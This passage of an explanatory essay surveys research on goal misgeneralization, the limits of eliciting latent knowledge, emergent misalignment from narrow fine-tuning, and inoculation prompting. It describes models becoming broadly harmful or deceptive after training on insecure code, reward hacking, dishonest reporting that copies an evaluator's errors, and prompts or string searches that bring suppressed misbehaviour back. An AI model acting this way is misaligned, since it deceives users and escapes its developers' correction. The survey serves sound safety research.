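Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. In a new setting, the agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. If it got stuck or ran into monsters, it would be failing for lack of capability instead. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause much worse results.

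To make "appears to pursue a goal" precise, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path: the agent is trying to reach some goal, or it is following a fixed set of responses. They calculate the path's probability under each explanation, averaged over many possible goals or many possible sets of responses. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the reward is low, they classify the case as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-seeking for an agent that went to the goal's old location and 6.7% for one that got stuck. The calculation is impractical in anything as complex as CoinRun.

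Shah and colleagues' definition covers systems trained without rewards. It adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning a little extra training or prompting would get it to do the task well. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or want anything.

Their main example is an agent that must visit colored spheres in an order that changes from one episode to the next. It gains reward for each correct visit and loses reward for each incorrect one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong route, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it could have noticed the problem,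 but no partner in training had ever been wrong, so it had never needed to check whether a partner's route was correct.

The reward was correct in both experiments, unlike in cases where designers reward the wrong thing. CoinRun's program gives 10 points for the coin wherever it is. The designers wrote their intention into the game, but the training levels did not reveal all of it.

### Which feature becomes the goal

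When rewards fit two goals equally well, the agent's prior determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed color rather than shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape guiding agents more than color did. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some with one goal and others with two goals in sequence, then let each agent choose between pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. The cross was the most influential shape. Both studies used image-processing networks and the same training algorithm, PPO, so whether such agents prefer shape or color probably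 depends on the particular shapes and colors.

However, each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young scored every object for each agent, and in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second.

They explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal's value to a fixed target, and more noticeable features get more of the increase. Suppose the target is 1 and shape gets four fifths of any increase. Training on a red cross gives 0.8 to "cross" and 0.2 to "red". If the next goal is a black cross, its value starts at 0.8 and needs to rise by only 0.2, so "cross" gains 0.16 and "black" gains 0.04. The agent now values a black cross at 1.00 and a red cross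 at 1.16, so it prefers its old goal to the new one.

Brown and Young's full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. After they fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it was good at predicting the choices of agents trained in two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. Each agent was trained only once, in one kind of maze.

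### More varied training

The obvious remedy is to add training levels where the competing goals require different behavior. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization fell sharply when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, and fell further as that share grew. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent went for coins anywhere, including places where none had appeared in training.

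Other tasks needed more varied training examples. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the upper right corner, then at random within a region around it. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer earned full reward.

In one of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward only for collecting apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields. In longer episodes, it kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. Its training had contained evidence that shields were not the goal, because collecting them had never earned reward. Training on 100-step episodes, in which the monsters often ran out, fixed the problem.

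An ideal learner would drop the rule "go right" after one level that clearly contradicted it. These agents did not, because training optimizes average reward, which barely falls when a rule fails on one level in a thousand. Varied data also helped small networks learn the syllable patterns, but in both cases someone had to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed during training, and designers can't anticipate all the ones that will later change.

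### Choosing levels by regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) try to make the training process find the important levels automatically. An agent's *regret* on a level is the highest expected reward possible there minus the agent's own expected reward. *Minimax regret* training aims to make the agent's highest regret on any level as low as possible. An adversary, another part of the training program, keeps selecting levels where the agent's regret is high.

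Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 999 levels out of 1,000. In the remaining level, a mouse that heads for the corner misses the cheese.

| What the mouse does | Average reward | Highest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1.000 | 0 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.999 | 1 |

Ordinary training can easily stop at the second kind of mouse, whose average reward is within a thousandth of the best. Under minimax regret, the adversary would repeat the one unusual level until the mouse learned to look for the cheese.

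Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument in general form, for training that gets within a small margin of its objective. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin, an agent can pursue the wrong goal everywhere and still count as successful under ordinary training. Misgeneralization is therefore possible but not certain, because the agent's prior could still favor the right goal. Under minimax regret, any agent that counts as successful gets within the margin of the best possible reward on every mix of levels, however rare the distinguishing ones were.

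Real training programs only approximate minimax regret. One method, PLR, keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of those levels. The program can estimate regret by subtracting the agent's recent average reward on a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there. The researchers also tried calculating the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in small mazes but usually not elsewhere.

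They compared these methods with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, in three maze games:

- **Cheese in the corner:** Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods produced the right one at 1%, and some did so at lower shares.
- **Cheese on a dish:** The wrong goal was to go to the dish, which usually held the cheese. Ordinary training needed only about 1% of distinguishing levels.
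- **Keys and chests:** The agent earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels usually had too few keys, so it could learn to collect keys for their own sake. Ordinary training again needed about 10%.

ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests game. An agent rarely does well by chance on levels with many keys and few chests, so its best reward so far was often far below what was possible. The estimate therefore understated the agent's regret, and the adversary didn't choose the levels the agent most needed.

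The methods also failed when there were no distinguishing levels at the start and the alterations could not create any. ACCEL could succeed even without any at the start if its alterations could move the cheese away from the corner. So someone still has to define a set of possible levels that includes the important ones, and the reward has to be right in all of them. Both requirements are much harder to meet in the situation that worries Arvan, in which a model holds real power over people, than in a game where a program can move the cheese.

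### Keeping more than one goal in mind

Another approach is to let the agent find several goals that fit its rewards and choose among them later. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe such an agent in *CoinRun*. It uses ACE, an algorithm from the company Aligned AI. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving rewards. ACE compared images from these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the right-hand end.

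The researchers then tried two ways of using the candidates. A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two. For the other agent, a person could look at a high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right goal, which takes one bit of information. That agent then trained on the chosen goal in the new levels, still without rewards from the game.

| Agent | Levels with moved coins in which it got the coin |
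|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, goal chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often just moving right is enough. Ordinary training added less than four percentage points, probably because the agent had learned to avoid monsters. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed, which is good evidence that it had the intended goal.

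Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Some of its advantage over the ordinary agent may come from extra practice on levels like those in the test. Because ACE is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily check how it arrived at two such convenient candidates.

Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then go right. Shah and colleagues give an example where two goals conflict. An assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how much weight she gives to a flight's cost, its stops and whether it is at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, but weights of 1, −5 and 2 fit her two past choices equally well and would make the assistant seek out expensive night flights. The average is 0, −5 and −0.5. An assistant that used it would avoid stops but ignore the price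 and do little to avoid night flights, so asking Alice would work much better.

In Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a learning system ask its trainer which rule was meant when several fit the examples. He starts from an old and possibly untrue story about a network trained to detect tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine. A person looking at the same pictures might notice both possibilities and ask which one the trainer meant.

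Many existing methods have a program select borderline cases for the user to label, but Yudkowsky explains why that might not help. A network that has learned to detect brightness would select images of medium brightness. The user would see meaningless patches of gray and label each one "not a tank." Those labels would train the network to require very bright light for a tank, without revealing that it had learned the wrong concept. To look for other concepts that fit the examples, Yudkowsky suggests blocking the one the network has already learned and training it again to see whether it finds another.

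A commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal objects that a moderately sophisticated system could already predict what a person would say about the two concepts, so the hard part is getting it to act on the answer. The proposal is still useful for a system that would act on the answer but has not detected the ambiguity. It works only if the intended goal is among the candidates. In CoinRun, the actor's "go right" and the critic's "go to the wall" were both wrong, so a person choosing between them could not have fixed the agent.

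### When every label is right

People can answer such questions only if they can judge the cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a broad class of training methods cannot guarantee this, even if human evaluators make no mistakes during training.

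In one of their examples, a model learns to classify code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels. Suppose the training code contains only bugs the engineer can find, and the model has become good enough to find others.

| Code | Where it appears | Honest answer | What the engineer would say |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | Training | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | Training | Faulty | Faulty |
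| Subtle bug | Only after training | Faulty | Correct |

The proof works as follows:

1. On all the training code, "report the truth" and "report what the engineer would say" give the same answers. They earn the same reward, and no other rule earns more.
2. On some code outside training, the engineer would be wrong, so the two rules give different answers.
3. By assumption, the training method is indifferent between agents that do equally well in training. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.
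4. It may therefore produce an agent that reports what the engineer would say.

As with abc and abd, the examples cannot change the odds between the two rules. The third step rules out using a known prior to choose between them. If the developers had good reason to think that training favors honesty, their method would no longer be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore limits what developers can be certain of, but it does not give the probability of a dishonest agent. A method might produce honest agents nearly every time without anyone being able to prove it.

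But the rival rule here is much less contrived than grue. A model trained on a lot of human writing can probably predict well what people would say, and may be able to report that as easily as the truth.

The developers could plant subtle bugs and label that code as faulty. This would rule out "report what the engineer would say", because the engineer alone would have called the code correct. The labels would still fit "report the label the whole labeling process would produce", and that process will also be wrong about something. The theorem applies to any source of labels, human or not.

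The conclusion is stronger if the labels contain mistakes that the model can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug and some of the training code contains it. An agent then earns the most reward by repeating the engineer's mistake, so every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. Here the reward itself is wrong, unlike in CoinRun.

Friedl and colleagues make simplifying assumptions that favor the developers. They assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of those variables. They count an answer as honest if the model assigns it the highest probability. A real model might divide up the world so differently that a question has no clear counterpart in its beliefs.

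The theorem also covers only training that depends on the agent's behavior. Researchers who could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity would have evidence to distinguish the two rules. Shah and colleagues likewise suggest selecting models that give good answers for good reasons, but warn that a deceptive model might learn to mislead these methods too.

### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

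The CoinRun agent received 10 points whenever it reached the right-hand end, so it made no mistake about its data in learning to go right. The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* goes further and argues that an agent may never have had the concept it supposedly misgeneralized. Evolution selected primates for passing on their genes, and some of them later invented condoms. Those primates had always pursued food, sex and other things that used to go along with genetic fitness; they did not start with a concept of fitness and then extend it badly.

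The practical concern in the essay is that the word makes the problem sound like a lack of intelligence. A smarter system would probably work out what its designers meant, as people might expect, but knowing what someone meant is different from pursuing it.

In the comments below the essay, one commenter replies that "generalization" just means that an agent was rewarded in some situations and then acted in others. The commenter says the "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, much as a programmer says that software did the wrong thing when it ran exactly as written. Another commenter finds "misgeneralization" misleading because it suggests that one generalization is naturally correct. This commenter proposes "malgeneralization" for an outcome somebody dislikes, but admits that people might take it to mean something malicious.

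The reply works for CoinRun as long as the word is understood to express the designers' point of view, because the intended goal was in their heads and in the game's code. The agent's critic was insensitive to coins, which shows that the agent had nothing like a person's idea of a coin as something to go and get. Only its behavior fitted the goal of getting the coin, and only while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

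Outside games, there may be no such code to consult. One of the CoinRun researchers concedes in the same discussion that it is "sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the situations used in training. If nobody has decided what the reward should be in a new situation, "misgeneralization" can only mean that the designers would object if they saw the result, and they may disagree.

### Whether a relational prior would have helped

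People solving letter puzzles tend to prefer rules stated in relations. A similar preference might have discouraged the CoinRun actor's rule, "go right", but it might not have affected the critic's rule, "touch the wall", because that rule describes a relation between the agent and an object, just as "touch the coin" does.

A preference for connected relations, as in structure-mapping theory, would favor whichever object was part of a causal explanation of the reward. The training levels did not show which object that was, because the agent was always at the wall when it reached the coin. A person would immediately guess the coin, but mostly because people already know what coins are for in games.

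In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave video game agents a list of the objects on the screen and explicit relations between them, such as the distance between two objects. The agents chose their moves with a decision tree that people could read. The Pong agent mainly used the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball.

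The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, so their vertical positions are almost perfectly correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the paddle the more reliable guide. When the researchers hid the opponent, the agent's score fell to about that of random play. Ordinary networks trained on the screen images failed the same way, so the explicit relations had not prevented the failure.

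They did make the problem easy to see and fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which then played well whether or not the opponent was visible. The people who chose which object to remove already knew that the point of Pong is to hit the ball.

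## Fine-tuning on narrow examples that changes behavior broadly

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned its goal from scratch, a language model already has many habits before fine-tuning, and a small set of new examples can change habits that seem unrelated to them. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant's code contained security flaws that the users had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to programming.

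The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. On open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning roughly harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. The figure rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

The training examples fit at least two rules, "write flawed code when someone asks for code" and "act against the user". These rules lead to different answers to a question about making money, but the training set contained only coding tasks.

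### The same code, requested openly

Two control datasets help to show what made the difference. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe them in detail.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Misaligned on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Help with a coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | Yes |
| Secure | Help with the same task | Secure code | No |
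| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | No |

The first and third datasets contain identical code, so the code alone cannot explain the effect. The datasets differ in how the answer relates to the request. In the first, the answer harms the interests of the person who asked, while in the third it gives them what they wanted. The model may have learned this relation instead of an attribute of the code, but that interpretation has not been tested. Betley and colleagues concluded that a dataset must implicitly encode malicious intent to have this effect, but their controls do not show whether the model represents intent, a relation, or something else that differs between the requests.

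A later test also found some misalignment in the educational control. Dubiński and colleagues, four of whom worked on the original study, repeated the control with GPT-4.1 and then put the test questions into a template about preparing materials for a class. The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never on the plain questions. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%. So an open request for insecure code prevents most of the spread, but in at least one model some misalignment remained and appeared when prompts resembled the training data.

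Another dataset is harder to reconcile with "act against the user". Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. When asked what music it likes, the assistant might answer "Out-of-tune recorder solos." Such answers don't harm or deceive anyone, yet the models trained on them became misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceives malign intent anyway. That could be true, but this explanation needs some independent way to tell which datasets contain malign intent.

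### How much of the effect is real

Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give misaligned answers even when it has no safety training to lose. Betley and colleagues showed this with a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 58.2% of the time when the format labeled the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", but only 5.6% when it labeled them "User_1" and "User_2". With secure code, the figures were 2.6% and 1.6%. The insecure code must therefore have changed the kind of answers the model predicts an assistant will give.

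The exact percentages are less reliable. Most studies use a few dozen questions or fewer and have another language model score the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that the results depend on the questions, the judge and the cutoff, and that these tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. They built a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behavior, such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and left out items from the same subject area as the training data. They applied it to eight open models and 13 datasets.

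Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviors had changed. Models trained on harmless answers to the same requests showed almost none of the effect, so the test prompts alone did not cause it. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

Superficial features of the data can also mislead. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the effect depended on response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior.

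### Economics answers with a political lean

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether fine-tuning on respectable data can change a model's behavior broadly, as fine-tuning on flawed data such as insecure code can. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, then had a judge model score each fine-tuned model's answers on other topics from 0 to 1, with higher scores further left.

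The right-leaning set moved answers on other topics an average of 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved them 0.168 to the left. Answers shifted on criminal justice and the environment, and even on food and vacation planning, but hardly at all on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. Scores from three other companies' judges showed almost the same pattern. Less artificial data had similar effects. Fifty workplace questions, answered in the style of a consultant who stresses diversity, produced a shift about 90% as large as the left-leaning economics answers did.

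The models also became slightly more likely to choose the literal direction that matched their politics. When asked to choose between left and right at a fork, or between port and starboard, the original model picked right or starboard 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54% and the left-trained model 42%. Choices between east and west did not change. An economist's political views give no reason to prefer starboard, so part of the change in behavior seems to follow associations between words.

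The right-trained model also became more extreme on prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, so the models did not simply adopt one side's politics. It scored 0.31 for extremity, compared with 0.37 for the left-trained model and 0.11 for the original model. Graham and colleagues say that the models seem to take on specific personas that depend on details of the data, and that the mechanism is unknown.

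The size of the effect varies with the model and the training data. With Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data roughly halved the shift in the left-trained GPT-4.1, but it was still significant in all ten political and social categories. In the right-trained model, the shift remained significant in only two of the ten.

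Graham and colleagues also put five of the training examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but much less of it on other topics, especially for the right-leaning answers. Neither they nor Betley and colleagues could produce broad misalignment by putting examples of insecure code in a prompt. The same model can therefore generalize differently from the same examples depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or sees them in a prompt.

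### Sports teams and stated beliefs

Two other studies found less orderly results. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name a team from the American South as its favorite (99 examples) and another to name a team from a coastal state (98 examples). He predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal, and chose nine political questions in advance.

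The prediction failed. Both models' answers changed, sometimes a lot, but mostly in the same way. Both supported abortion and the right to bear arms more than the original model did. Terry suggests that the models may have simply learned to express opinions, since the original usually says it has none. They had also become less coherent, and one explained a rating by writing "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". Training a third copy to name a favorite color would have helped to show whether sports had anything to do with the changes.

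*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares two ways of giving a model a belief. After training on conversations in which the speaker stated liberal or conservative views, models answered political questions differently, changed less on more distant questions, and behaved differently on a task that measures gender bias. Other models trained on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy or medical overdiagnosis as facts. Their attitudes changed on those subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. The study concludes that stated preferences spread to actions more readily than implanted facts do. However, the two groups also learned about different subjects, and liberalism may be connected to more things than the gig economy is.

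The wording of an answer can matter as much as its content. Graham and colleagues trained one model on accurate food-safety advice rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine. Its score for pushing back when users described dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. This experiment changed only the tone of the answers, whereas the insecure code experiments kept the answers the same and changed the requests. In both cases, the model generalized from what the examples suggested about the speaker.

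### Why the broad reading wins

By the size principle from the infant experiments, if every example of "act against the user" involves code, a learner should doubt that the rule is that broad. But fine-tuning normally scores only the assistant's answers, not the probability of the user's requests. The narrowness of the requests therefore provides no evidence against the broad rule, and which rule the model learns depends on its prior.

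Domingues and colleagues sort the proposed explanations into three groups. According to the first, the model already contains a misaligned persona, learned from human writing, which fine-tuning strengthens. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features that correspond to such personas and control the effect. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues produced misalignment with very small additions to nine layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which fits the idea that training mostly amplifies something already in the model. The large difference between "Assistant" and "User_2" fits it too.

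A second explanation is that the model generalizes from the intent or context that the examples imply. The best evidence for this is the educational control. Both explanations could be true, since a hint of malice in the examples could select the malicious persona.

The third concerns the training process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared broad and narrow solutions directly and found the broad one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but ordinary training does not usually produce that result.

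Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules for how fast the model learned at each stage. No schedule clearly produced a model that fitted the financial examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, as a narrow solution would. Across other models and datasets, misalignment usually grew as the model fitted its training data more closely. The search is only modest evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because it covered one model and one dataset and varied only the schedule.

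They also found that fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts. The activity a test prompt produced before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variation in how well the model behaved on that prompt afterward. How far the effects of fine-tuning spread thus depends partly on which prompts the model already treated as alike.

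Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, which would explain how narrow examples can change behavior broadly. Suppose malice on a coding prompt is the sum of a general part and a part that applies only to code. Both start at 0, and the examples require a total of 1. If training raises the two parts at the same rate, each stops at 0.5, and the model shows malice of 0.5 on questions unrelated to code. A purely narrow solution would need a coding part of 1 and a general part of 0, but nothing in the data lowers the general part once it has risen. The behavior of Brown and Young's agents, which came to value both "red" and "cross" after training on a red cross, is consistent with this explanation.

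Ordinary conversations in the training data would push the general part down. The sketch then predicts a general part of 0 and a coding part of 1, so the model would seem harmless until someone mentioned code. Dubiński and colleagues found something close to this when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string.

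In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of seafood recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer to someone bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip. The harmless recipes were distinguishing examples that ruled out "always harm the user", which limited when the model was harmful but didn't limit the kind of harm. The model learned something closer to "harm the user near the sea" than to "poison the fish".

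These explanations make different predictions, but Domingues and colleagues note that nobody has yet been able to test them against each other, because researchers have supported each one with a different mix of models, data and training methods.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

If a model generalizes broadly because the training examples imply something about the assistant, a developer could change what the examples imply. Tan and colleagues do this with *inoculation prompting*. They add to each training example an instruction to show the unwanted trait, and remove the instruction when they use the model. The behavior in the examples then follows from the instruction, so the examples no longer suggest that the assistant behaves that way by default.

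Their simplest test used math answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English but still often in capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals. The examples alone could not separate the two habits, because they always occurred together.

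For insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment on unrelated questions, though the model still wrote insecure code. The same instruction worked for the unpopular tastes and for a dataset of *reward hacking*, in which the assistant exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The instruction's meaning mattered: one saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked, but a similar one saying only that the model writes code did not.

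Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training has less to change. In the calculation above, an instruction that already produced malice of 0.9 would leave only 0.1 to learn, and the general part would reach 0.05 instead of 0.5. Tan and colleagues regard the educational control as a kind of inoculation, because its users also requested the kind of output they received.

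Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues cite a company report that the technique reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning.

### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training context. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model then showed substantial misalignment under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

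An instruction opposite to the inoculation prompt can also trigger the behavior. One dataset contained 90 answers, all in a distinctive format, that gave details matching Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, without naming him. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when a question used that format. Inoculating it with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in most training runs when there was no system prompt, but repeating the instruction raised the rate to almost 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also made the model call itself Hitler at a substantial rate, although results varied greatly between runs. A different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

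*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that restored a suppressed trait most strongly were those that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted the trait's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. A prompt and its negation share most of their words and structure, so they may well produce similar states. The evidence is correlational and comes from two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models.

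Riché and Warncke (2026) argue in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that any fixed phrase in the training prompts, even an irrelevant one, can tie whatever the model learns to that phrase. When the phrase is absent, every new trait weakens, including the ones the developer wanted, so a test without the phrase could make inoculation look successful. This probably explains part of the effect but not all, since irrelevant instructions did little to reduce misalignment in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

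The inoculation prompt becomes a weaker trigger for misalignment when training is closer to Anthropic's setup. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When they repeated the inoculation prompt after training, 21.6% of answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers from a model that reasoned first reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The rate still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning, so the reasoning text accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

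### Clean examples, new tokens and adapters

Several 2026 methods try to keep the benefit of inoculation while making the unwanted trait harder to bring back. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026), the developer finds a small share of training examples, 5% in the main experiments, that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. The developer puts these under many ordinary prompts and repeats them until they make up a quarter of training. All other examples get the inoculation prompt.

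Ordinary inoculation never shows the model how to behave when the prompt doesn't ask for the unwanted trait. The clean examples do, so they distinguish the rule "do this when told to" from the rule "always do this". In all six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less often under prompts that did not request it. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, which suggests that their ordinary prompts matter. It is important to keep bad examples out of the clean set, but inoculating a few good ones by mistake does little harm. A user who types the inoculation prompt can still bring the trait back.

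In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English instruction with a new token that no user can type. They first teach the model the token's meaning from about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the unwanted trait and one without, changing nothing in the model except the token. They then use the token as the inoculation prompt during training, and the developer deletes it before release. On a task about reckless sports advice, a Qwen model trained with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when the English description of the trait was typed in, compared with 0.1% when the model was trained with the new token.

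The method failed against sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the wanted trait. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the unwanted behavior instead of deleting it. An attacker with access to a model's weights could find strings of text that brought much of that behavior back in two of the three models.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, gave a new "quarantine" token a meaning before fine-tuning by training on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky advice with the quarantine token in its prompts. Misalignment on other kinds of test fell from 0.41 to 0.17. However, ordinary inoculation prompting did at least as well, similar prompts still brought misbehavior back, and the result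 did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

All these methods assume that a prompt or a trained token can produce the unwanted trait. That assumption can fail when a model refuses to write hate speech, for instance, or doesn't yet have the ability the developer wants to keep it from learning. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, instead use an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. They train one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait, freeze it, and attach it while a second adapter learns the actual task. Then they discard the first adapter.

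In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher unfamiliar to the model. With the frozen adapter attached, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting could not prevent the model from learning the cipher. The simplest version of the method also left fewer and weaker accidental triggers. Versions that kept more of the wanted trait left more triggers. Across nine setups, the uncertainty was too large to say how much better the adapters are than older methods.

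To use any of these techniques, a developer has to suspect the unwanted trait in advance and be able to describe it or collect examples of it. That is feasible for insecure code, but someone fine-tuning a model on odd musical tastes or on pricing advice for small businesses would have little reason to write "You are a malicious, evil assistant" at the top of every example.

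## Giving networks human-like priors through training

Inoculation prompting works on one unwanted rule at a time. A more general approach is to change the network's prior so that it tends to learn the rule people would choose, even when nobody has anticipated the alternatives. Some researchers have tried to train such a prior into ordinary networks using people's descriptions, mistakes and similarity judgments.

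### Descriptions of grid patterns

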